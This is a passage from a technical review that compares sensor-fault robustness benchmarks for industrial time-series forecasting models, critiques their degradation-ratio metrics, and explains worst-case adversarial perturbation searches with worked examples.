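| GRU | recurrent | 0.239 | 0.462 | 0.595 |
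| LSTM | recurrent | 0.258 | 0.502 | 0.641 |
| Mamba | state-space | 0.305 | 0.718 | 0.519 |

DLinear, a linear model that treats trend and seasonal pattern separately, had the lowest test error and the lowest robustness score. Recurrent networks, which read one time step after another and carry a memory forward, had the three highest robustness scores. Windmann and colleagues suggest that these networks withstand faults earlier in the window because they give more weight to recent readings. If so, their advantage should shrink when a fault lasts until the latest reading.

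DLinear may still be the better choice for a plant with faulty sensors, despite its lower robustness score. The score multiplies a model's relative performance under ten faults. If DLinear's losses were spread evenly over them, its relative performance under each would be about 0.88, the tenth root of its score of 0.275. Dividing its clean error by 0.88 gives an error of roughly 0.29 under each fault, and the same calculation for LSTM gives 0.52. If a single fault caused all the damage, the errors under that fault would be 0.94 for DLinear and 0.78 for LSTM. These conversions are crude because they apply averages over six datasets to a score built from individual windows. But Windmann and colleagues report that most of the faults did moderate harm, so DLinear probably remained more accurate under many of them.

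The scores also vary widely between datasets, with standard deviations of 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for LSTM, so the ranking may not hold in another plant.

The two models had fairly similar errors on the validation data. On the test data, which come from a different period, error rose by 19 percent for DLinear and 95 percent for LSTM. DLinear therefore handled the change between periods best, even though it handled the injected faults worst. LSTM's high test error also makes its score look better. A fault that moved both models' forecasts equally far and raised DLinear's error by 39 percent would raise LSTM's by only 20 percent.

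### Where the rankings part in SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench covers four forecasting tasks, each with 96 hours of input. Two require predicting a single target 6 hours ahead, either fine-particle pollution in Beijing or the power of a wind turbine. The other two require predicting every channel 96 hours ahead, one for 7 transformer channels and the other for 862 road-traffic sensors. Windmann and colleagues compared five trained models, a method that repeats the last value or the last day, and the pretrained model Chronos-2.

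An engineer might choose a model by its clean error or by its degradation ratio. For each choice, the table shows the chosen model's error under its own worst fault.

| Data | Lowest clean error | Lowest ratio | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.352 | TSMixer, 0.414 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.397 | GRU, 0.368 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.566 | GRU, 0.707 | DLinear, 0.548 |
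| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.759 | DLinear, 0.806 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On three of the four datasets, the most accurate model on clean data was not the most accurate under faults, but its error under faults was only 8, 3 and 4 percent above the best available. The model with the lowest ratio had an error 18 percent above the best on the Beijing data, 29 percent on the transformer data and 11 percent on the traffic data. Choosing the model with the lowest ratio worked better than choosing the most accurate model on clean data only for the wind turbine. The leaders in the table were the same in all three training runs.

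The results also suggest that an architecture's robustness depends on the dataset. DLinear, which came last in 2025, had the lowest ratio of the seven models on traffic (1.18) and the highest on Beijing air (1.63).

Chronos-2 is a *foundation model*, meaning that it was trained on a large collection of time series and can be applied to new data without further training. On the Beijing data, its clean error was 0.349, only slightly better than the 0.353 from repeating the last value. On the wind turbine data, its clean error was 0.401, worse than the 0.389 from repeating the last value. Its ratios on these two datasets were the second lowest, but they are weak evidence in its favor given its high clean errors.

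On the other two datasets, its ratios were the highest of any model, at 1.45 and 1.91. The traffic result is more worrying because its error on clean traffic data, 0.602, was the third lowest. Under its worst fault, the error rose to 1.15, and only repeating the previous day's values did worse.

Frozen sensors did the most damage in both cases. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on the task may have trouble telling a frozen sensor from a stable process, but they did not test this. Chronos-2 was the only foundation model they tried. They tuned its competitors on each dataset, trying up to 40 settings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from the lack of adaptation.

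### Ratios from 1 to 555 in TS-Fault

Zhao and colleagues tested 21 models on six datasets: four recordings from electrical transformers, the electricity use of 321 customers, and 21 weather variables. Each model received 336 past steps and forecast the next 96. The tests used four families of faults. One distorts the shape and timing of an event, another falsifies the relation between channels, a third changes the regime of the series while hiding readings, and a fourth spreads an error from one sensor to others. Applying each family at five severities to all six datasets gives 120 configurations. The table shows seven of the models.

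| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

The last column averages the ratios of the six datasets, so it differs from the quotient of the other two columns. The three foundation models had the highest ratios. TimesFM's was the highest, although its clean error was the second lowest, and Chronos and Moirai had the next highest ratios. LSTM's error barely changed when the inputs were perturbed.

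To compare whole rankings, Zhao and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of n models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, or −0.51 without the foundation models. They conclude that choosing a forecaster by its error on clean data can be worse than choosing at random.

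They also compared the clean ranking with the ranking under each fault family. The correlations were 0.93 for distorted events and 0.95 for false relations between channels, but only 0.03 for regime changes and 0.06 for spreading errors. The two high correlations are weak evidence about robustness because those fault families raised no model's error by more than 18 percent in the median configuration, which left little room for the ranking to change.

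### Are accurate models more fragile?

The correlation of −0.54 is between clean error and relative degradation, which a small clean error inflates. SensorFault-Bench shows this on the transformer data. When Windmann and colleagues had DLinear forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead, its degradation ratio was 1.25 and its fault-time error was 0.548. When it forecast only the oil temperature 6 hours ahead, with the same inputs and faults, its fault-time error was lower, at 0.112, but its ratio was 6.19 because its clean error was just 0.018.

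The table below uses the published results of all three benchmarks to check how much the denominator matters. A negative number means that models with lower clean error tended to do worse on the other measure.

| Benchmark and data | Models | Clean error and relative score | Clean error and fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark | 9 | −0.58 | not published |
| SensorFault-Bench, Beijing air | 7 | −0.54 | 0.11 |
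| SensorFault-Bench, wind turbine | 7 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| SensorFault-Bench, transformer | 7 | −0.32 | 0.64 |
| SensorFault-Bench, traffic | 7 | −0.57 | 0.71 |
| TS-Fault | 21 | −0.54 | 0.05 |

Accurate models mostly look fragile when judged by relative scores, but every negative correlation that can be checked disappears when fault-time errors are used instead. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the individual SensorFault-Bench values are weak evidence. However, the shift between the columns is the same on all four datasets. The results support the claim that a low clean error doesn't guarantee a low error under faults, which is more modest than the claim Zhao and colleagues make.

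Zhao and colleagues rank models in TS-Fault by their median relative degradation. Half of the configurations come from the two families that do almost no harm and half from the two that do a great deal, so the median falls roughly at the boundary between mild and severe results. A few configurations near that boundary can determine a model's rank. This probably explains why TCN ranks first and LSTM second, even though TCN's median degradation under regime changes was 900 percent and LSTM's was 9 percent.

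Still, the denominator can't explain everything, because TimesFM's error during faults was about 200 times LSTM's and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, foundation models also had the largest absolute increases. The size of the faults is a more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues don't give it in standard deviations, but it can be estimated from the error of the forecaster that repeats the last value, which shows how far the last reading is from the true future values. That error averaged 129.5 over all four families. It was near 1.2 for two of them, so it must have averaged about 258 for the other two. If the data were standardized, as the clean errors suggest, the last reading in those two families was typically about 16 standard deviations from the truth.

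The same calculation gives about 5 standard deviations at the mildest severity and 24 at the highest. The largest constant offset in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75. Both benchmarks include the same hourly transformer data and a method that repeats the latest cycle. That method's ratio was 1.29 under the worst fault in SensorFault-Bench and averaged 231 in TS-Fault. A simple range check would catch many readings 16 standard deviations from normal before they reached a model.

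Faults of this size mainly test whether a model's output can follow its input far outside the normal range. An LSTM or GRU passes its memory through functions whose output can't exceed 1, which limits how far the forecast can move. A linear model has no such limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that recurrent memory dilutes the fault. An easy test would be to limit the inputs of all 21 models to the range of the training data and see how much of LSTM's advantage remains.

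The regime-change family raises a deeper objection, because it rewrites the trend, seasonal pattern and noise from some point in the input onwards but keeps the recorded future, which follows the old regime, as the target. Suppose an electrical load is normally 50 MW, and the input shows it climbing by 1 MW an hour for the last 20 hours, to 70 MW. A model that extrapolates the climb predicts 80 MW for ten hours later, while one that ignores it predicts 50 MW, which TS-Fault would count as correct. But Zhao and colleagues' own example of such a change is a power grid entering emergency operation, and in a real emergency the load might well reach 80 MW.

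Nothing in the window distinguishes the two cases, so the test rewards models for discounting the sensor readings, whether or not that is appropriate. This family strongly affects the overall result because it accounts for 537 of the 884 errors that grew at least tenfold. A fairer test would add recorded windows in which the regime actually changed and score the same models on both kinds of window.

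The number of windows is a smaller problem. Each TS-Fault configuration has 20 pairs of clean and faulty windows. If errors vary between windows with a standard deviation as large as their mean, an average over 20 windows has a standard error of 22 percent of the mean, compared with 1 percent for the 10,000 windows in SensorFault-Bench. The 120 configurations together have 2,400 pairs, which are enough to separate LSTM's 0.78 from TimesFM's 163 but probably too few to show whether PatchTST, at 86.6, is better than TimeXer, at 88.0.

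A model can also look robust because it has learned little from its input. LSTM's clean error in TS-Fault, 0.733, is about midway between the best model's and the error of roughly 1 that comes from always predicting the average. Zhao and colleagues trained all their neural networks for at most ten passes through the training data, at one learning rate. They doubt that more tuning would change the pattern, but it might well make LSTM more accurate and more sensitive. On the transformer data in SensorFault-Bench, GRU had the lowest ratio, 1.06, but its clean error of 0.664 was higher than the 0.634 from repeating the previous day.

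GRU's ratio on the wind turbine was again only 1.06, but a network that made no use of its sensors could not have forecast the turbine's power as well as GRU did. Its clean error was within 3 percent of the best, and its fault-time error was the lowest of the seven models in all three training runs.

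## Which faults matter most in industrial monitoring

How much a sensor fault matters in a plant depends on how often it occurs, how much it harms the prediction and how long it goes unnoticed. For one type of fault, the harm in a year is roughly

faults per year × hours each one lasts × increase in squared error while it lasts.

Suppose a plant's data link fails ten times a year for two hours, and each failure adds 0.5 to the squared error of a standardized target. Summed over the hours of failure, the yearly total is 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10. A temperature probe also develops an offset once a year. The offset adds only 0.1, but nobody notices it for 60 days (1,440 hours), so its total is 1,440 × 0.1 = 144. In a stress test, the link failure would appear five times as harmful as the offset, but the offset does about 14 times as much harm over the year. If technicians checked the probe against a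 reference every week, the offset could last at most 168 hours and its total would drop below 17.

Stress tests measure only the increase in error. Estimates of how often faults occur and how long they last have to come from other sources, and the evidence for them is much more limited.

### How often faults occur

Missing readings are the easiest fault to count because they leave visible gaps in an archive. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, counted them in 300 runs (called shots) of MAST, a British fusion experiment that held a plasma for two to three seconds at a time.

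| Measurement | Average share missing | Largest share missing | Shots without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current and coil currents | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Magnetic flux loops | 3.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Soft X-ray cameras | 1.9% | 34.1% | 15 |
| Light from hydrogen (D-alpha) | 14.4% | 42.5% | 7 |
| Plasma density (interferometer) | 15.0% | 42.5% | 23 |

The current readings were never missing, which Gupta attributes to their importance for real-time control. The density and D-alpha instruments shared a trigger, so when it fired late, both lost the same readings at the start of the shot. A test that picks failing channels independently would rarely remove exactly these two together.

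In the data behind SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues found gaps of up to 24 hours in the Beijing pollution readings and of more than 13 hours in the wind turbine's power readings. In the test periods, 1.34 percent of the values to be forecast were missing for Beijing and 0.22 percent for the turbine. Other stations and turbines probably had more gaps, because the selection favored long usable records. They also dropped some of the turbine's channels because of much longer outages, and each of these channels had at least one gap of more than 35 days.

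A drifting or frozen sensor keeps producing readings, so it leaves no gap in the recorded data. Counting these faults requires a second sensor, a recalibration record or a technician's judgment, so published rates probably understate how common they are relative to gaps. Sharma and colleagues found that rates also differ greatly between sites.

### Faults that go unnoticed

One way to detect a faulty reading is to forecast it from earlier readings and raise an alarm if the forecast is far off. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) tested this method on hourly readings from 12 electricity meters at nine sites. They altered stretches of six readings in ten ways and measured how well the forecast errors separated altered readings from normal ones.

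Missing readings can be detected without a forecast, so Wen and Chen left them out of the averages. Spikes and sudden drops were comparatively easy to detect. Frozen readings, delayed readings and distorted seasonal patterns were hard for every model to detect. Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, was the best at ranking slow drifts and level shifts above normal readings, but most of its alarms were false.

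False alarms were a general problem. The alarm threshold was set at the level that 5 percent of the training errors exceeded, or about 438 hours a year for each meter. With LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, the alarms caught 36 percent of the altered readings, but only 6.5 percent of all alarms were correct. An operator who gets about 14 false alarms for every real one will probably stop checking the alarms.

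Frozen readings are hard to detect this way because they start out correct. If a meter freezes at 40 kW in the early afternoon, its reading stays close to the forecast until the building's consumption changes. The test may understate the difficulty, because Wen and Chen altered only the readings under examination and kept the forecaster's input history clean. In live operation, the frozen value enters that history, and a model that relies on the previous hour's reading soon forecasts 40 kW too. A slow drift can also go undetected because the forecasts follow it.

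Checking for exact repetition is a simpler test for frozen sensors. It works well for a signal that always fluctuates a little, but a meter in an empty building may correctly report the same value all night.

### Wrong values or lost readings

SensorFault-Bench has the most detailed comparison of harm by fault type, though only for forecasting models. The table counts how many of the benchmark's seven models had their largest error under each fault.

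| Data | Number of targets | Worst fault (number of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | 1 | noise (4), attenuation (2), frozen sensor (1) |
| Wind turbine | 1 | noise (4), offset (3) |
| Transformer | 7 | frozen sensor (5), gap in all channels (2) |
| Traffic | 862 | gap in all channels (6), frozen sensor (1) |

Wrong values did the most harm in 13 of the 14 results with a single target. When models forecast every channel, lost readings did the most harm in all 14 results. Stretching or compressing the signal was never the most harmful fault. For Chronos-2 on the traffic data, the largest degradation ratio was 1.91 for lost readings, 1.32 for timing faults and 1.12 for wrong values.

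The broad group that the worst fault belongs to is a more reliable finding than the exact fault. When Windmann and colleagues redrew the Beijing test windows, the worst fault changed for up to three of the seven models, but its group changed for only one. Reversing the direction of offsets and spikes left the group unchanged in all 28 results, as did fixing the share of affected channels.

Noise ranks first partly because of the benchmark's severity limits. A forecaster that repeats the last reading passes any error in that reading into its forecast. An offset of b then adds b² to the squared error, and noise with standard deviation s adds s² on average. At full severity, s is 1 and b is 0.75, so noise adds about 1.8 times as much squared error as an offset (1/0.75²). The largest spike adds only about 0.6 on average, because it rarely hits the last reading.

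This arithmetic fits the published results closely. Noise should raise this forecaster's error by about 0.13, averaged over severities and the random choice of channels. The measured increases were 0.124 on the Beijing data and 0.125 on the wind turbine data. If the benchmark had allowed offsets of up to 1.5 standard deviations, they would have harmed the same forecaster more than twice as much as noise.

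Trained models can average out noise, but averaging does not remove an offset. That may be why offsets were the worst fault for GRU and PatchTST on the wind turbine. This benchmark therefore does not show that noise is the main danger for probes that drift by more than 0.75 standard deviations.

### Forecasting one channel or seven

The four datasets differ in the number of targets, the number of channels and the forecast horizon, any of which could explain why the worst fault changes. Windmann and colleagues separated two of these factors on the transformer data. They kept the seven input channels, the 96 hours of history and the faults the same, and varied only what the models had to forecast. Each cell gives a model's worst fault and its degradation ratio under that fault.

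| Model | All seven channels, 96 hours | All seven channels, 6 hours | Oil temperature, 96 hours | Oil temperature, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated past values | gap, 1.29 | gap, 1.64 | noise, 1.97 | noise, 7.50 |
| DLinear | frozen, 1.25 | attenuation, 1.27 | attenuation, 1.77 | attenuation, 6.19 |
| GRU | gap, 1.06 | gap, 1.19 | attenuation, 1.40 | noise, 5.60 |
| ModernTCN | frozen, 1.22 | gap, 1.35 | noise, 1.82 | noise, 6.08 |
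| TSMixer | frozen, 1.17 | gap, 1.32 | attenuation, 1.72 | attenuation, 6.04 |
| PatchTST | frozen, 1.31 | frozen, 1.35 | attenuation, 1.76 | attenuation, 6.22 |
| Chronos-2 | frozen, 1.45 | frozen, 1.44 | attenuation, 1.69 | attenuation, 5.97 |

At the 96-hour horizon, predicting only oil temperature instead of all seven targets changed the worst fault from lost readings to wrong values for all seven models. At 6 hours, the same change occurred for every model except DLinear, whose worst fault with seven targets was already attenuation, a wrong-value fault. Shortening the horizon had less influence, changing the type of worst fault only for DLinear with all seven targets. Windmann and colleagues trained the models once per setting, but the pattern is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

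The paper does not explain why sensor faults harm forecasts of oil temperature less than forecasts of all seven channels. One likely reason is that a large mass of oil warms and cools slowly, so an old temperature reading stays nearly correct for hours. The other six channels measure electrical load, which can change much faster, and a gap in the readings hides those changes. The results for PatchTST at 96 hours fit this explanation. A frozen sensor added 0.135 to the average error over seven channels, whereas no fault added more than 0.084 to the error for oil temperature.

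If that is right, the target's rate of change matters more than the number of targets. A model with a single, rapidly changing target might lose more accuracy from a gap than from noise. The very high ratios in the last column arise instead because the clean errors are only about 0.02.

### Evidence from the other two benchmarks

In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues found that missing data did the most harm overall, though this fault also changes the forecast target. Recurrent networks and Mamba were more robust to it than the other models. Most other faults had moderate effects, which varied more between datasets than between models.

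Windmann and colleagues show the effect of each fault severity for one case, DLinear on a small water-treatment plant. Temporarily sampling too fast or too slowly did no harm, but outliers and a switch that flickered between two valid states both did considerable harm. The plant records one reading a second and the window covers 90 seconds, so tank levels may change too little for a wrong sampling rate to matter. The sampling result may not hold for a machine that completes a cycle every few seconds.

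The sampling tests in both benchmarks distort part of the window, after which the signal catches up. Neither benchmark tests a channel that arrives late throughout the window, as it would over a slow network. The low harm from timing faults in these tests is therefore weak evidence that constant delays do little harm.

TS-Fault reports much more extreme results. The table covers all 21 forecasters, and its last column gives the share of results in which the error grew at least tenfold.

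| Fault family | Median increase in error | Tenfold or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted event in one channel | 3.7% | 0% |
| False relation between channels | 0.1% | 0% |
| Regime change with missing readings | about 18,000% | 86% |
| Error that spreads between sensors | about 1,400% | 56% |

Zhao and colleagues compare fault families that differ in size as well as in kind, so their comparison does not support their conclusion that faults are catastrophic when they alter the mechanism behind the data and mild when they alter only the observations. They define difficulty separately for each family. For a distorted event, it depends on the event's height, duration and shift in time. For a spreading error, it depends on the original error, the number of channels it reaches and how strongly it affects them. The same difficulty level can therefore mean a much larger disturbance in one family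 than in another. As estimated earlier, the last readings in the two harmful families were typically about 16 standard deviations from the future values.

A single figure also covers all the root faults from which the errors spread, so an engineer can't tell from it whether a frozen root sensor is worse than a drifting one.

TS-Fault does not show that faults do more harm in systems with more sensors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they do because TimesFM's degradation ratio was 2,090 on the 321-channel electricity data and 334 on the hourly data from a seven-channel electrical transformer. But its error during faults was slightly lower on the electricity data, at 214 compared with 234. The ratio was higher there because the clean error was about 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the transformer.

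False relations between channels have a tiny effect on a forecaster because it can largely predict each channel from that channel's own past. The same fault could do far more harm to a soft sensor, which depends entirely on the relations between channels.

### Losing the latest readings

Gupta tested how losing different parts of the input affects forecast error. Four models forecast the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead from 150 milliseconds of readings in 18 channels, including the plasma current itself. XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, received summary statistics such as the mean, slope and last value of each channel. The other three, all neural networks, received the full signals. The table shows the increase in root mean squared error when zeros replaced the lost readings.

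| Lost readings | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of all values | 145% | 57% | 85% | 201% |
| The plasma current channel | 73% | 140% | 89% | 28% |
| The first 60% of the window | −1% | 0% | 53% | 29% |
| The last 20 to 60% of the window | 8–37% | 212% | 143–205% | 68–168% |

Losing the first 90 milliseconds of input did not affect the LSTM, but losing the last 30 milliseconds tripled its error and made its forecasts worse than always predicting the average. Losing more than the last 30 milliseconds had no further effect. XGBoost appears much more robust, but Gupta only approximated the gaps for this model by altering its summary statistics, and considers the figures conservative.

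Replacing missing readings with zeros probably causes much of the harm. A plasma current of zero means that the plasma has gone, so the model receives false evidence of a collapse. When Gupta repeated the last valid reading instead, the LSTM's error rose by only 1.7 percent for a 15-millisecond gap and by 15 percent for a 30-millisecond gap. Repeating the last reading also removed almost all the harm that random losses caused to the LSTM and the Transformer. Longer gaps at the end of the window remained harmful because an old reading contains no information about what has happened since.

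The common gaps in the MAST data were less harmful than some rarer ones. The density and D-alpha instruments lost about 15 percent of a shot on average, mostly at the start. For a two-second shot, that is 300 milliseconds, twice the window length, so the first few windows could lack both signals entirely. Removing both signals raised every model's error by less than 20 percent.

Gupta argues that heat and electromagnetic interference tend to make sensors fail just before a disruption, the sudden collapse of the plasma, but the 300 shots do not establish this. A tokamak expert cited in the paper says that sensors on other machines more often fail after the disruption has begun. A gap in the latest readings is clearly serious for these models, but it is unknown how often one occurs early enough to spoil a warning.

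Gupta suggests that the density and D-alpha signals mattered so little because they were often missing from the training data, so the models learned to predict without them. Another possible reason is that the signals add little once the model has the plasma current as an input. Training the same models on complete shots only would help to decide between these explanations.

Losing the plasma current channel harmed three of the four models more than losing any other kind of measurement, which is unsurprising because the models were predicting that channel's future values. The remaining measurements may still have contained information about the current, however. When the main current sensor failed on Alcator C-Mod, an American tokamak, operators calculated the current from other magnetic sensors, and disruption prediction caught as many disruptions as before. The models in Gupta's test evidently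 had not learned to infer the current from other measurements.

Gupta also turned the forecasts into a disruption alarm that sounds when the predicted current falls below a threshold. The LSTM gave an alarm before 26 of 50 disruptions with clean data, none when zeros replaced the last quarter of the window, and all 50 when the training mean replaced it instead. Every test shot ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always sounds would also score 50 out of 50. The test therefore cannot show whether the last result is a recovery, as Gupta presents it.

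### Noise and missing readings together

Most tests inject one fault at a time, but a neglected sensor can be noisy and unreliable at once. Zhabko, Laktionov and colleagues (2026), in *Agroclimatic Forecasting Under Degraded Sensor Data*, combined the two faults in data from a field weather station in Ukraine. They compared twelve models that forecast the next reading and reported R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target.

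With clean data, ridge regression, a linear method, predicted temperature with an R² of about 0.98, so its squared error was about 2 percent of the variance. With noise of 0.05 to 0.10, presumably in standard deviations, the error was 3 to 5 percent for ridge regression and a decision-tree method. With noise of 0.10 and a fifth of the readings missing, the tree method's R² stayed above 0.85, so its error could have been nearly 15 percent. The combination may therefore be several times as harmful as noise alone. One possible reason is that software that fills a gap with the last reading repeats that reading's noise throughout the gap.

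### A ranking for each type of model

The rankings below combine harm, frequency and the chance that a fault goes unnoticed. "Measured" means that a test has compared how much faults harm models of that type. The frequency and duration of faults are inferred throughout.

| Rank | Forecaster | Soft sensor | Predictor of remaining useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen sensor (measured) | Frozen sensor (measured) | Slow drift or offset (inferred) |
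| 2 | Slow drift or offset (measured) | Slow drift or offset (inferred) | Frozen sensor (inferred) |
| 3 | Gap (measured) | Delay between channels (inferred) | Noise (inferred) |
| 4 | Noise (measured) | Noise (measured) | Gap (inferred) |
| 5 | Wrong sampling rate (measured) | Gap (inferred) | Delay between channels (inferred) |

For forecasters, a gap can do as much harm as a frozen sensor, but it ranks lower because software detects it immediately and can warn the operator. Noise ranks below drift because it is visible on a chart and a filter can reduce it. If the target changes as slowly as the oil temperature, drift probably ranks first. Any of these faults is more serious when it affects the latest readings of the target's own channel.

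For soft sensors, a frozen channel ranks first because it was the worst fault for seven of nine models in tests by Brandt and colleagues. The frozen value in those tests could be up to three standard deviations too high, so the offset may have caused part of the harm. Drift ranks second because a soft sensor has no recent true value to reveal the growing error. Delays rank third because they break the relations between channels that the estimate depends on. Gaps rank last only if software flags them and the model has learned to work without the missing channel.

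Some methods estimate battery charge by adding up the measured current over time, so even a small offset accumulates. An error of 0.1 A over ten hours amounts to 1 Ah, or 2 percent of a 50 Ah battery. A network that receives only the last 12 seconds of data does not accumulate errors this way, so drift in the current sensor probably matters less for it than a frozen voltage reading.

For remaining useful life, sensor drift matters more than noise or a few missing cycles because wear usually changes the readings slowly over many cycles. Short gaps therefore have little effect and noise largely averages out, but drift can look like wear or hide it. Suppose an engine's exhaust temperature rises by 10 °C over its last 200 cycles. A thermocouple that reads 2 °C too low hides a fifth of that rise, and a model that relies on it overestimates the remaining life by about 40 cycles. A frozen thermocouple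 is worse if nobody notices it, because the engine then appears to have stopped wearing.

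## Searching for the most harmful perturbation

A stress test covers only the faults that the tester thought to include. A worst-case search uses optimization to look for an adversarial perturbation, the most harmful change in a given set. Windmann and colleagues draw fault severities at random and average the damage, whereas a search reports the worst damage it finds. That result is hard to interpret without knowing what the search maximized, which changes it allowed and how thorough it was.

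### What the program maximizes

In regression, the program usually maximizes the squared error. Let δ be the change to a reading and ε the *budget* of its channel, the largest change that the test allows. The task is to

maximize (f(X + δ) − y)², with |δ| ≤ ε for every reading in every channel.

The largest error always occurs at either the highest or the lowest output the model can reach within the budgets. An engineer can therefore run two searches, one that pushes the output up and one that pushes it down. For remaining useful life, the upward search matters more because overestimates are more dangerous.

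*Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that moves the prediction by a chosen amount. An engineer can compare the size of that change directly with the accuracy listed on a sensor's data sheet. If an error of 0.2 °C can push an estimate out of its tolerance band, a thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C is not good enough for the model.

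### One step or many

The simplest search takes a single *gradient-sign step*. It calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to each reading, then moves every reading by its full budget in the direction that raises the error:

δ = ε × sign(slope).

Suppose the invented battery model uses only the latest voltage v and temperature u, both standardized, and predicts a charge of 65 + 10v − 4u. At v = −0.2 and u = 1.2, it predicts 58.2 percent. If the true charge is 60 percent, the error is −1.8, and the slopes of the squared error are 2 × (−1.8) × 10 = −36 for voltage and 2 × (−1.8) × (−4) = 14.4 for temperature. The step therefore lowers the voltage and raises the temperature. Suppose the budgets equal the accuracy of the instruments, which is 0.005 V (0.025 standard deviations) for voltage and 0.5 °C (0.1 standard deviations) for temperature. The prediction then falls to 57.55 percent,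 and the error becomes −2.45.

The repeated version takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. If a change exceeds its budget, the program cuts it back to the limit, an operation called projection. The search below uses steps of 0.04.

| Step | Change in voltage | Change in temperature | Prediction (%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 58.20 | −1.80 |
| 1 | −0.025 (cut from −0.04) | 0.04 | 57.79 | −2.21 |
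| 2 | −0.025 | 0.08 | 57.63 | −2.37 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.10 (cut from 0.12) | 57.55 | −2.45 |

For a linear model, a single step and repeated steps end at the same point because the slopes of the model's output are constant. A neural network's slopes vary with the input, so one large step can overshoot. In the household power forecasts of Mode and Hoque, a single step became less effective as the budget grew, while repeated steps kept raising the error. Some individual forecasts also shifted by much more than the average. At one hour, for example, repeated steps cut the convolutional network's forecast from 2.10 kW to 0.37 kW.

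If the clean prediction is exactly right, every slope of the squared error is zero and neither version changes the input. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes the standard extension, which starts from a random point within the budget. Searching separately for the highest and lowest output also avoids this problem in the battery example, since the slopes of the output are still 10 and −4.

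### Errors that a sensor could make

Budgets based on each instrument's accuracy still allow errors that no instrument would make. *Smoothness* limits exclude errors that jump from one reading to the next. For example, a model might estimate the heating rate by subtracting the second-to-last reading from the last, using a thermometer that can be wrong by 0.5 °C. Without a smoothness limit, the worst error in the rate is 1 °C per step. If the thermometer's error can change by only 0.05 °C between readings, the worst error is 0.05 °C per step. The limit makes no difference for a model that averages the readings, because its worst error comes from a constant offset of 0.5 °C, which is already smooth.

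Su and colleagues also point out that most searches treat each window separately, even though successive windows overlap and share readings. A search may therefore raise a reading in one window and lower it in the next, but a real sensor record can't contain both values. Su and colleagues instead combine the slopes from all the windows that contain a reading and change it by the same amount in every window.

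In the heating-rate model, searching each window separately, without the smoothness limit, can find perturbations that make every estimate 1 °C too high. But in a single consistent record, the errors in successive rates cancel except at the two ends. Over 100 windows they add up to at most 1 °C, so the average overestimate is at most 0.01 °C.

When the search is for sensor faults, its physical limits should depend on which errors the instrument could make. A simple range, such as 0 to 100 percent for humidity, is easy to enforce. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which tests fast approximations of a nuclear cooling simulation, goes further and requires the altered inputs to correspond to plausible operating conditions. That requirement is wrong for sensor faults, because a broken thermometer can easily produce a combination of readings that the process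 itself never could.

The most direct way to restrict the search to recognizable faults is to vary the settings of a fault formula instead of individual readings. With 21 offsets, 21 gains and 30 possible starting points, trying every combination for one channel takes only 13,230 predictions. The search may miss a slightly more harmful setting between the values tried.

### Few channels, or channels other than the target

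A real fault usually affects a few sensors, so a search should also limit how many it alters. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) applied this limit to a model that forecast ten series jointly, and they also ruled out changes to the history of the series whose forecast they were attacking. Their program first searched without a limit on the number of series, then kept the changes to the few series it had altered most and reset the others.

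On electricity data, altering one of the nine series other than the target raised the forecast loss by 20 percent, altering five raised it by 102 percent, and altering all nine raised it by 190 percent. A forecaster can therefore fail even when the target's own sensor works perfectly. A soft sensor has no channel for its target, so input perturbations can only reach it through other series.

The search must also cover which channels to perturb. With two faulty sensors among seven channels, there are only 21 possible pairs, so an engineer can run a full search on each. The nuclear study changed up to 10 of 102 inputs, and there are about 21 trillion ways to choose 10. It used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients and repeatedly varies the most harmful candidates found so far.

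Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, restricted the number of time steps instead. They altered fewer than 10 percent of the steps in forecasts of household power use and reported errors up to 2.42 times as large, measured only on the altered steps. If a tenth of the steps had 2.42 times the usual root mean squared error and the rest stayed the same, the error over the whole record would rise by about 22 percent. The way they selected steps may also inflate the result. Their method alters steps where the forecaster's prediction interval is unusually wide, which they treat as a sign of confidence. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, so some of these forecasts were probably poor before the inputs were altered.

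### Results for soft sensors and fuel cells

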